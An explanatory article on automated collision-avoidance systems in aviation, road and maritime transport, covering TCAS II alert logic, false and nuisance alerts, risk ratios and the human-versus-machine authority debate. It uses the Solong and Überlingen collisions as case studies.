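# Automated Collision Avoidance: How Reliable It Is and Who Decides, Machine or Operator

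## What collision-avoidance systems do and how their errors are counted

A collision-avoidance system detects an approaching aircraft, vehicle, ship, satellite or hillside and intervenes in the last seconds or minutes before impact. Depending on the design, it warns the operator, gives the operator instructions, or works the controls itself. Large airliners have had to carry one since the 1990s. Many new cars brake on their own when a crash is imminent, and trains, ships and spacecraft have versions too. Disputes about these systems are mostly about whether the machine or the operator should have final control when they conflict, which is hard to resolve without knowing how often each is wrong.

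Jet airliners collide in mid-air too rarely for engineers to compare two collision-avoidance designs by counting crashes. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate at roughly one collision in 650 million flight hours, compared with about one in 4 million for private and other non-airline flying in the United States. Engineers therefore count alerts, near misses and simulated encounters, all of which need careful definitions.

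### Detect, predict, choose, act

All these systems go through the same four steps. The first is to detect the other object. TCAS II, the rule-based system that airliners carry, sends out a radio query about once a second, and the transponder on a nearby aircraft (a radio that replies automatically) sends back its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a small antenna gives a rough direction. According to Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, TCAS II never tells a pilot to turn because the bearing is not accurate enough to choose between left and right. TCAS II cannot detect a glider that has no transponder. Cars use radar and cameras, which need no reply from the obstacle, but the software has to work out what the obstacle is.

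Next the system has to predict whether the two paths will meet. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the handbook of the European air-traffic organisation, the key idea dates from 1956, when John Morrel of Bendix Aviation proposed measuring danger in time instead of distance. Divide the range to the other aircraft by the speed at which that range is shrinking:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{range}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

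An aircraft five nautical miles away is 20 seconds from reaching another if they are closing at 900 knots, and a minute away if they are closing at 300 knots. An alarm set to a fixed distance would treat the two cases alike. These times assume that both aircraft keep flying straight, which becomes less likely further into the future. Kuchar and Drumm put the limit for accurate avoidance decisions at 30 to 40 seconds ahead.

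The system then selects a manoeuvre. TCAS II projects a climb and a descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical room. Its successor, ACAS X, picks the option with the lowest penalty in a precomputed table. A car usually just brakes. A person or the system must then carry out the manoeuvre. In an airliner this is usually the pilot, and the TCAS II calculation allows five seconds for the pilot to start responding. The instruction comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the projected collision, so the reaction alone can take up a third of the available time.

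### The layers in front

In aviation, collision avoidance is the last of three layers of protection. The first is airspace design and traffic planning, which, for example, puts eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is traffic control. Controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and give instructions when two are about to get closer. Collision avoidance begins when both of these layers have failed. It also involves people, since pilots look out of the window and controllers have their own conflict alarm on the ground. If all three layers fail, the aircraft may still miss each other by chance, which EUROCONTROL counts as a final barrier and calls "providence".

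The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, keeps the last layer strictly separate. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that planners may not count collision-avoidance systems when they calculate whether the second layer is safe enough. The ICAO concept therefore does not allow aircraft to fly closer together in return for carrying the equipment, although some people argued that this would let airlines recover its cost. It also requires the layers to be independent, so that the avoidance system does not rely on the parts whose failure it is meant to cover, and compatible, so that properly separated traffic does not set it off.

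Because a collision-avoidance system is a backstop, controllers apply the same procedures to aircraft with and without a working one, and need not know which is which. For the same reason, the general European rules let an airliner fly for up to ten days with its system out of service, though German airspace allows only three. This would be reckless if the ordinary safety of air traffic depended on the system.

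Road layout and traffic signals help keep cars apart, but road traffic has no equivalent of an air traffic controller. The driver alone provides the second layer of protection, and often the third as well, so results from aviation may not hold for cars.

### A scale of authority

Detecting and predicting are almost always the machine's work. The argument is over the last two steps, choosing and acting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent, on the ground that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For collision avoidance a scale of five points is enough:

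- Inform. ACAS I, a simpler airborne system, shows the pilot nearby traffic as an aid to looking outside. It never proposes a manoeuvre.
- Advise. A forward collision warning in a car in effect tells the driver to brake, and the driver is free to judge that there is no need.
- Give binding advice. TCAS II first issues a traffic advisory (TA), which only points out the other aircraft, and then if necessary a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction such as climb or descend. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, but has to comply unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way.
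- Act, with an override. On many newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the RA while the crew monitors it, and the pilot can take over by hand. In September 2021 about a third of A330s and of the A320 family flew with this function enabled, by the figures EUROCONTROL cites.
- Act alone. A driverless taxi with nobody at the wheel brakes or swerves, and there is no one in the car to overrule it.

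The next four sections argue for points on this scale. Informing and advising go together there, since in both cases the operator decides.

A system's place on the scale depends as much on the rules as on the hardware. Kuchar and Drumm describe TCAS II as certified only to advise, because it has no information about bad weather, terrain, aircraft without transponders or what the controller has just said. In most airliners it cannot move the controls, but the procedure that pilots train to follow makes its advice binding.

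### Missed, false and nuisance alerts

A missed alert occurs when a collision threatens and the system gives no alert or gives one too late. A false alert occurs when there is no real object or conflict. EUROCONTROL gives the example of two military jets with older transponders flying so close together that their replies overlap. A nearby airliner's receiver decodes the wrong altitude, and the crew may get an instruction to avoid an aircraft that is actually at a different altitude. A nuisance alert occurs when the equipment works as designed but the operator does not need the alert.

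Nuisance alerts can be common. Kuchar and Drumm report 1,725 resolution advisories in about 200,000 flight hours around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006, or one every 116 hours, which was typically ten times the rate around European airports. They attribute the difference partly to American controllers often letting pilots keep their own distance by eye in clear weather, an arrangement TCAS II cannot detect.

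Conventions sometimes differ on when an RA counts as "not needed". EUROCONTROL's handbook defines an RA as a nuisance unless, without it, the two aircraft would at some point have been simultaneously within 750 feet vertically and 1.2 nautical miles horizontally (2 nautical miles above about 10,000 feet). The handbook also describes "operationally unnecessary" RAs between aircraft approaching parallel runways, about 600 feet and one mile apart, which are not nuisances under the numerical definition. A nuisance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

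Those parallel approaches also show why lowering one kind of error tends to raise another. Suppose two aircraft on straight paths are going to pass each other at a distance *d*, with relative speed *v* and *t* seconds to go. Their range is $\sqrt{d^2 + v^2t^2}$, and dividing it by the closing speed gives

$$\tau = t + \frac{d^2}{v^2 t}$$

The second term hardly matters when the aircraft are far apart. When they are close, it grows without limit, so the estimated time to collision rises while they are still converging. This is usually fine, because they are going to miss each other. But if one turns towards the other at the last moment, an alert based on this estimate would come too late. TCAS II therefore holds τ at an earlier, smaller value once the aircraft are within 1.7 miles of each other. This allows it to alert in time if one turns late, but it also produces alerts on some parallel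 approaches where neither aircraft turns. Removing the feature to prevent those alerts would bring back the missed ones.

Any alert threshold involves a trade-off. Alerting earlier gives the operator more time, but more of the alerts concern aircraft that were about to level off or turn away anyway. Better sensors and logic can improve this trade-off but not eliminate it. In a European simulation of 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, cut the number of resolution advisories (RAs) from 1,624 to 638. But it gave an RA in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. According to EUROCONTROL, the encounters in which ACAS Xa gave no RA all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and simulation showed no harm to safety from the missing RAs.

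What makes false and nuisance alerts so stubborn is the rarity of real conflicts. Take an illustrative case (the numbers are invented). One encounter in 10,000 is a real conflict, and a system detects 99% of these while alerting in 1% of the rest. In a million encounters there are 100 real conflicts, of which the system catches 99. There are also 999,900 harmless encounters, and 1% of those is 9,999 alerts. So

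$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

and about one alert in 100 is real, from a system that most people would call 99% accurate. Perfect detection would barely change this, since it adds a single real alert to the pile. Cutting the alert rate in harmless encounters to 0.1% would bring the share up to about one in 11. If the only way to do that were a stricter threshold that caught 90 of the 100 conflicts, missed alerts would go from one to ten.

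Early designers faced a similar problem. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built prototypes that worked properly in staged encounters, but evaluators concluded that in busy airspace around airports they would sound so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. Staged encounters don't show the effect of the arithmetic above because the conflict in each test is arranged in advance. Pilots also can't tell during an alert whether it is necessary. EUROCONTROL insists that judging whether an RA was needed takes recorded data and hindsight.

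### Near collisions and the risk ratio

The standard measure of safety, as opposed to alerts, is the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs). An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Katz and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC is an actual collision below 0.1. The measure is convenient because a simulation can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore the shape of the wings.

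The usual score for a system is then the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

Kuchar and Drumm define the risk ratio as the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Zero would be perfect, 1 means the system makes no difference, and anything above 1 means it does harm. The review by Katz and colleagues is otherwise a good guide to the field, but its definition mentions only the probability without the system. To estimate the ratio, engineers build a statistical model of close encounters from radar recordings, draw many encounters from it, and run each one twice from the same starting conditions, once with the system and once without.

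Because the risk ratio is relative, it doesn't measure how high the collision risk was without the system. It also depends on which encounters are simulated. Katz and colleagues cite a roughly 62-fold reduction in risk for TCAS II when both aircraft have it and both crews respond, a ratio of about 0.016. In the European simulation that tested ACAS Xa, the ratio for TCAS II was 0.049. Both figures come from models, and they probably differ more because of the mix of encounters and equipment than because of the avionics.

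The numerator includes both NMACs the system failed to prevent and NMACs it induced. An NMAC is induced when the aircraft would have passed safely but the system's advice brought them together. For example, if there are 1,000 NMACs without a system and 50 with it, the ratio is 0.05 whether the system failed to prevent all 50 or induced 20 of them. Nuisance alerts do not affect the ratio unless they lead to an NMAC, so a design can score well even if crews learn to ignore it.

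### Three meanings of "reliable"

People use "reliable" for at least three properties of these systems. The first is that the equipment works, meaning the unit is switched on and the transponder replies. The second is that the decision is right, meaning the alert comes when it should and the manoeuvre is good. The third is that the machine and operator together avoid the collision.

Analysts measure equipment failures and decision errors in different ways. Kuchar and Drumm analyze equipment failures with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate breakdowns, and test the second-by-second decisions in simulation. They then combine the two results. The 0.049 above is what EUROCONTROL calls a "logic" risk ratio. It covers the decisions but leaves out, among other things, how well the surveillance works, so it doesn't measure the safety of the whole system in service.

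The third property can be far worse than the other two. In Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of European airspace, TCAS II had a risk ratio of about 0.02 when both pilots followed their instructions. When one of them did not respond, it was 0.23, with the same equipment and the same logic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happened in one encounter in ten. The average would be

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.23 = 0.041$$

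or twice the risk that remains when everyone complies. EUROCONTROL names the response of pilots as the most important single factor in how well TCAS II performs.

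## The case for leaving the final decision with the operator

Airline pilots' organisations want the crew to keep the final decision, even though automating it could reduce the large added risk from pilots who do not respond to alerts. Maritime law gives ship masters a similar role. The argument is that the operator knows things the sensors miss, can recognise a false alert, has the legal duty to avoid the collision, and will lose the skill to step in if the machine makes every decision.

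### The legal duty

In the United States, federal aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and "the final authority" on how to do so (section 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break the other rules. AOPA, an American pilots' association, compares this power to that of ships' captains in the days of sail and warns that the responsibility is just as heavy.

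The US Federal Aviation Administration tells airlines in *AC 90-120* that carrying a collision-avoidance system neither alters nor diminishes the crew's responsibility or authority. The British version of the European rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, keeps the pilot responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on resolution advisories (RAs).

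It is less clear how much freedom this leaves a pilot during an RA. The 2003 wording of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, but the same chapter makes RAs binding unless following them would endanger the aircraft. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to read "full authority" as the power to refuse a dangerous RA, not as permission to fly a manoeuvre the pilot prefers.

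Ship masters have more discretion. Under *Responsibility (Rule 2)* of the international collision regulations for ships, as published in the US Code of Federal Regulations, obeying the other rules does not excuse neglecting "any precaution which may be required by the ordinary practice of seamen". Masters must also consider special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, which may make it necessary to depart from the rules "to avoid immediate danger". A computer that applied the steering rules perfectly would therefore sometimes do the wrong thing, so somebody has to recognise when to depart from them.

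This argument supports having a competent person on the bridge more strongly than it supports letting that person choose the manoeuvre. Rule 2 puts the duty on the vessel, its owner, its master and its crew without specifying how they should work out what to do. Legislators could also move the duty elsewhere, as the later discussion of liability covers. Being the person who must currently answer for the decision in law doesn't make someone the most likely to get it right.

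### What the operator knows

One reason to leave the final decision with pilots is that they may well know about storms, terrain and controller's instructions that TCAS II cannot take into account. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argues more generally in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) that pilots should always "be able to take over full control when desired", because an automatic system may not suit an unforeseen situation. It adds that taking over should not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

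*The ironies of human factors* (2025) presents a broader version of this idea. It calls variation in how people work an "indispensable asset", because procedures, training and automation would seldom work unless people adapted them to circumstances that nobody had planned for. Engineers usually treat this variation as a defect and use those same measures to reduce it.

The same knowledge should help an operator dismiss a false or nuisance alert. In the invented example earlier, where about one alert in 100 was real, a machine that acted on every alert would make about a hundred needless manoeuvres for each necessary one. A crew on a parallel approach may be able to see that the aircraft beside them is staying on its own path. But ICAO warns in its procedures that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the RA, and that visual judgements can mislead, particularly at night.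 A pilot with a few seconds to decide would find it hard to tell a false alert from a real one, whereas controllers and ships' officers often have minutes to check.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

The classic argument about losing skill comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her reasoning runs as follows:

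1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator gets whatever tasks are left, which are the ones the designers could not work out how to automate.
2. Those tasks are mainly to monitor the machine and to take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires practised hands. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to come when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual.
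4. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the situation too. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once must do so on very little information.
5. Monitoring is not an easy job either. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.
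6. Nor can the operator check the machine's decisions as it makes them, if the reason for installing it was that it decides faster and better than a person.

She concludes that automation leaves the operator with a job that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone actually running the process. For collision avoidance, this would suggest that the operator should keep making the decisions, with the machine in support.

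Bainbridge also suggested remedies, such as having operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies and not just set responses. She noted that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

The skill argument applies only partly to collision avoidance. Pilots rarely receive resolution advisories, so leaving the decision with them gives them little practice, and most of it has to come from a simulator anyway. The argument applies better to ships, because officers in busy waters judge approaching traffic on most watches.

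Two passages in Bainbridge's paper also count against leaving everything to the operator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also thought it inappropriate for a computer to give instructions to someone who merely carries them out, because the computer could operate a more reliable mechanism directly. This is a problem for the view that pilots should keep the controls but obey every RA.

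### IFALPA's conditions for automatic avoidance

IFALPA had to apply its principles to a real system when European regulators certified an Airbus A380 mode that lets the autopilot fly RAs, and it did not object. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), IFALPA accepted that the mode avoids both overreactions and manoeuvres in the wrong direction, and set out what any such system should do.

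Three of its conditions protect the crew's authority or limit when the machine may act. The system should warn the pilot before it changes the flight path. The pilot should be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. The system should not act below 1,500 feet above the ground, to reduce nuisance activations during take-off and landing. However, this last condition also removes automatic protection near airports, where traffic converges.

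IFALPA's other conditions deal with how well the system flies. It should be able to carry out every kind of RA, with a manoeuvre just large enough to resolve the conflict and gentle enough not to injure people in the cabin. Displays should show clearly that the manoeuvre will avoid the other aircraft. Afterwards, the system should be able to guide the aircraft back to its cleared path. IFALPA also wanted it integrated with the other critical warnings, so that the crew knows which warning takes priority.

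IFALPA (2026) still lists the 2014 paper as its position on automatic avoidance. So the pilots' own federation insists that a person be able to cancel the machine's avoidance decision, but not that a person make every such decision. This is close to the position that the machine should act unless overridden. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much warning the crew should get and where the system should be inactive. IFALPA gives no minimum warning time, and each second of warning delays a manoeuvre that already has little time to work.

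### An alert for the controller

For decades, air traffic controllers have used short-term conflict alert, a ground-based system that warns them but takes no action itself. It predicts each aircraft's path from its position, speed and altitude, which it gets from surveillance radar. It can also use the altitude the controller has cleared or the pilot has selected, which helps it avoid unnecessary alarms when an aircraft is about to level off. If two aircraft seem likely to come closer than a set distance, the system marks them on the controller's screen and sometimes sounds an alert.

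EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for the system give a warning time of up to two minutes. The controller must assess the situation without delay and, if necessary, act to keep or restore the required distance between aircraft. Staff can also use their knowledge to adjust the alerts beforehand, for example by suppressing them for aircraft flying in formation or throughout a military exercise area.

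However, the controller cannot move the aircraft. After noticing the alert, the controller has to work out a solution and radio it to a pilot, who reads it back and then manoeuvres. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, analysed 180 incidents in Europe involving ground or airborne alerts. The ground alert came on average 26 seconds before the aircraft lost their required separation en route, and 20 seconds before in the approach areas around airports. Controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and pilots usually took about another 10 seconds to begin the manoeuvre. Crudely adding these averages suggests that near airports the manoeuvre often began at about the time the aircraft lost separation. The aircraft were still some way from colliding at that point, since the required distances are large. The sample was biased towards serious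 incidents, so routine alerts may go better.

Controllers did not react to about 14% of the alerts. Some may have missed the danger, while others may have correctly judged that they did not need to act, a freedom that supporters of this position want them to have. The percentage does not distinguish between these cases. EUROCONTROL warns that a controller may fail to understand an alert "for the same reasons that left the potentially hazardous situation undetected". People tend to look for information that supports a decision they have already made. A warning may therefore be least effective with the controller whose mistake caused the problem, even though that controller also knows the most about the traffic.

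### The closest point of approach

A ship's officer usually has more time. Radar shows the range and bearing of another ship, and a series of echoes shows how it is moving relative to the officer's own. Officers used to plot the echoes by hand. Modern radar sets do the calculations and can sound an alarm when the predicted distance at closest approach and the time until then fall below limits the officer chooses.

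Let $\mathbf r$ be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and $\mathbf v$ its relative velocity. If both ships hold their course and speed, the time until they are closest and their distance at that moment are

$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf v}{\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf v}, \qquad d = |\mathbf r+\mathbf v t^*|$$

Suppose the other ship is 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, so $\mathbf r=(3,4)$, and is moving west and south at 12 knots each relative to one's own ship, so $\mathbf v=(-12,-12)$. Then

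$$t^*=\frac{36+48}{144+144}=\frac{84}{288}\text{ hours}=17.5\text{ minutes}$$

In that time the other ship moves 3.5 miles west and 3.5 miles south in relative terms, to $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. The closest distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$ nautical miles.

The case for human judgement is strongest here, because the radar can calculate this figure but can't determine whether it is safe. If the relative speed southward were 16 knots instead of 12, the ships would collide after 15 minutes. An officer who expects the other ship to speed up or turn for a harbour has reason to act early, and 17 minutes is enough time to radio the other ship, alter course and check the result.

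### The *Solong* collision

Operators who have time to avoid a collision may not use it. One morning in March 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the east coast of England with about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel aboard. According to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*, which covers early findings from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the tanker had been there since the previous evening. Visibility varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. The fuel caught fire, and the fire spread to containers on the *Solong*.

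Riviera reported that the *Solong*'s captain had been alone on watch since 07:00 and that the ship was making about 16 knots when it struck at 09:47. At that speed a ship covers two miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in 56 seconds. A visual lookout might have given very little warning, but radar works in fog, and an anchored tanker is about as simple a radar target as there is. Plotting it on radar at eight miles would have given half an hour's notice. A lack of detection technology is therefore an unlikely reason for the captain's failure to avoid the tanker, though these facts do not explain that failure.

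Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* describes the *Solong*'s lone watch as a breach of the requirement for a lookout at night and in fog, a requirement the MAIB had stressed after earlier collisions. Crowley, the tanker's operator, replied that watch requirements differ for anchored ships.

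Supporters of leaving the decision with the officer can argue that this was a badly kept watch, and that the remedy is a second person on watch, better displays and better training. Bainbridge's proposals partly support them. She wanted alarms for any rare event that an operator must notice quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", though she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. But an alarm only helps if the officer leaves it on. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* describes the MAIB's July 2025 annual report, which concluded that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use the alert functions they have. Out-Law News adds that merchant-ship collisions and groundings showed no sign of falling, and that the MAIB asked whether newer technology could do the watchkeeper's job better,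 a question that leads towards autonomous ships.

Leaving the final decision with the operator is safer only if operators who get good information usually act well and in time. Ships' officers often have a quarter of an hour to act, while pilots have seconds. The *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from Europe's air-traffic research programme SESAR, records that pilots often do not respond to resolution advisories in exactly the way TCAS II is designed for.

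## The case for obeying the machine: TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Since 2003, international procedures have required airline pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even when a controller tells them to do something else. One reason for this rule is that the computer usually judges the danger better than the pilot. A stronger reason applies even if it doesn't. When two aircraft with TCAS II meet, the pilots receive paired instructions, and each instruction is safe only if the other pilot follows theirs.

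### From radio query to instruction

TCAS II tracks aircraft up to about 40 nautical miles ahead, 20 to each side and 15 behind, and about 9,000 feet above and below, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report on the Überlingen collision by the German accident bureau, the BFU. Katz and colleagues write that it queries other aircraft every five seconds or every second, depending on how threatening they are. For each aircraft, it keeps recalculating τ, the range divided by the closing speed, which is 30 seconds for an aircraft 6 nautical miles away and closing at 720 knots.

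The alert thresholds vary with altitude. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the same accident, gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet as 48 seconds for the traffic advisory (TA) and 35 for the RA, if the aircraft also seem likely to pass too close vertically. At 720 knots, those times correspond to 9.6 and 7 nautical miles. In the 13 seconds between the two alerts, the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre, because the traffic display is too imprecise to steer by and nothing would coordinate the manoeuvre with the other crew.

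TCAS II chooses an RA in two steps, which Katz and colleagues describe in simplified form. It first chooses the sense, climb or descend, by making the comparison described earlier, which allows five seconds for the pilot to react. It then projects the possible instructions in that direction, from weak to strong, and picks the weakest that leaves enough vertical room.

Suppose an airliner is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and another is flying level 750 feet above it. They are 35 seconds from their closest approach. If nobody acts, the first aircraft will climb 875 feet in that time and pass only 125 feet above the second. The real projection includes a gradual change of vertical speed, but to keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes the change is instant once the pilot reacts.

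A standard climb is what the aircraft is already doing, so it leaves 125 feet. In a descent, the aircraft rises another 125 feet while the pilot reacts and then loses 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, ending 1,375 feet below the other. The sense is therefore down. The candidates are then:

| Instruction | Change in height by closest approach | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the climb to 500 feet per minute | +375 feet | 375 feet |
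| Stop climbing | +125 feet | 625 feet |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | −625 feet | 1,375 feet |
| Descend at 2,500 feet per minute | −1,125 feet | 1,875 feet |

Katz and colleagues use a required separation of 400 feet in their example. The first option falls 25 feet short of that, so the pilot hears an instruction to level off. A full descent would leave more than twice the room, but it would also take the aircraft further from the altitude the controller expects, and perhaps towards a third aircraft.

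The real logic has many more rules. For example, it withholds an RA if the other aircraft's track is very uncertain. After the first instruction, it also keeps checking the result and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

### Why one pilot's disobedience is so dangerous

If both aircraft have TCAS II, their units exchange messages over the transponder link. When one unit selects a climb for its own aircraft, its message prevents the other from selecting a climb, and the other unit must select from the remaining options. Occasionally both units select the same direction at almost the same moment. Each transponder has a unique numerical address, and the aircraft with the lower address keeps its selection while the other switches. The address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but any tie-break works if both units apply the same one.

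Now take two aircraft flying level at the same altitude, 35 seconds apart. The crew of A receive an instruction to climb and the crew of B an instruction to descend. With the same simplified arithmetic, a manoeuvre at 1,500 feet per minute moves an aircraft 750 feet by the time they meet. The vertical separation is then:

| | B descends, as instructed | B stays level | B climbs, against its RA |
|---|---|---|---|
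| **A climbs, as instructed** | 1,500 feet | 750 feet | 0 |
| **A stays level** | 750 feet | 0 | 750 feet |
| **A descends, against its RA** | 0 | 750 feet | 1,500 feet |

If B's pilot obeys, A's pilot can halve the separation by doing nothing, or reduce it to zero by flying the wrong way. The aircraft would be just as safe if both pilots did the opposite of what they were told, but the pilots have no way to arrange this. Neither can see what the other has chosen until the other aircraft moves, and by then much of the half-minute has gone.

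Pilots' extra knowledge, cited in the previous section as a reason to leave the decision with them, therefore counts for less here. A captain may know about a storm or what the controller has just said, but it matters most which way the other captain is about to go. Driving on the right is similar. The right side is no safer than the left, but a driver who chose a side case by case would be dangerous because other drivers could not predict the choice.

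Katz and colleagues estimate from modelling that collision risk falls about eightfold when only one aircraft has TCAS II, compared with the 62-fold reduction when both have it and both crews respond. The case for obeying TCAS is weaker if the other aircraft has only a transponder. Its crew receives no matching instruction, so the case depends on the quality of the advice.

### One controller in Zurich

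On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany, and both were at 36,000 feet. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace.

Only one controller was working. The other had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians reorganising the system that night had put the radar into a fallback mode without the visual part of short-term conflict alert. The controller did not know the visual alert was missing, and nothing on his screen showed that it was. The BFU estimated that it would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

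A delayed Airbus was also approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller had to handle it on a second screen and a second radio frequency at the next workstation. He tried several times to telephone the airport, but the technicians had switched off the main lines and the backup had a fault. At 21:33:24 the conflict alert worked at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, where controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. Their rules did not let them instruct aircraft in another centre's airspace without first coordinating with the controller in charge.

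To keep the aircraft properly separated, the controller needed to start the Tupolev's descent by 21:33:49, but he noticed the conflict a minute later. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) thought that the BFU had said too little about how to assess the risks of such technical work in advance. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed opportunities to learn from two similar near misses. But TCAS is the last layer of protection when air traffic control fails, and it was working in both aircraft.

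### The last fifty seconds

The BFU used the cockpit recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer to reconstruct what followed. Some of the distances below are interpolated between the computer's readings.

| Time (UTC) | Nautical miles apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both crews receive a TA. |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to "expedite". The message takes nearly eight seconds. |
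| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | As he finishes, both crews receive an RA: climb for the Tupolev, descend for the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 21:34:58 | 6.7 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 6.5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down." |
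| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his instruction. The Tupolev's pilot, who had just eased the descent, steepens it again two seconds later. |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | The Boeing's crew receive an instruction to increase their descent, and comply. |
| 21:35:13 | 3.7 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right at 36,000 feet. It is ahead to their left and has already left that altitude. |
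| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller has turned back to the Airbus and does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | The Tupolev's crew receive an instruction to increase their climb. The copilot mentions it again. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

TCAS worked as intended. It issued the resolution advisories (RAs) 36 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. The RAs were for the Tupolev, which was roughly 50 feet higher, to climb and for the Boeing to descend, so their paths would not have to cross. A EUROCONTROL team simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

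The Boeing's captain did almost everything right. His copilot had left for the lavatory 12 seconds before the TA, so the captain was alone at the controls when the RA came. Even so, he reached the required rate of descent 12 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot. But the two crews' responses put them in one of the zero-separation corners of the table above, and his obedience to the RA could not prevent the collision.

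### What the crews had read

The Tupolev crew's flight manual gave contradictory guidance. It ranked looking outside and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. A table listed the response to a climb RA under the heading "Recommendation to the crew", but another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. The FAA summarises the investigation as finding that each crew followed the procedures it had learned. This is too simple, because the Tupolev crew's manual supported following the controller but also prohibited the descent.

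The confusion extended well beyond one airline. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority, but it also instructed pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with a clearance. ICAO clearly warned against manoeuvring opposite to an RA, but the warning was in an annex of mainly technical specifications, where few pilots would look. Its operating procedures left the response to the pilot's judgement and did not cover a conflict with a controller. A leaflet from the European aviation authorities advised following the RA in such a conflict, but it had no legal force for either aircraft.

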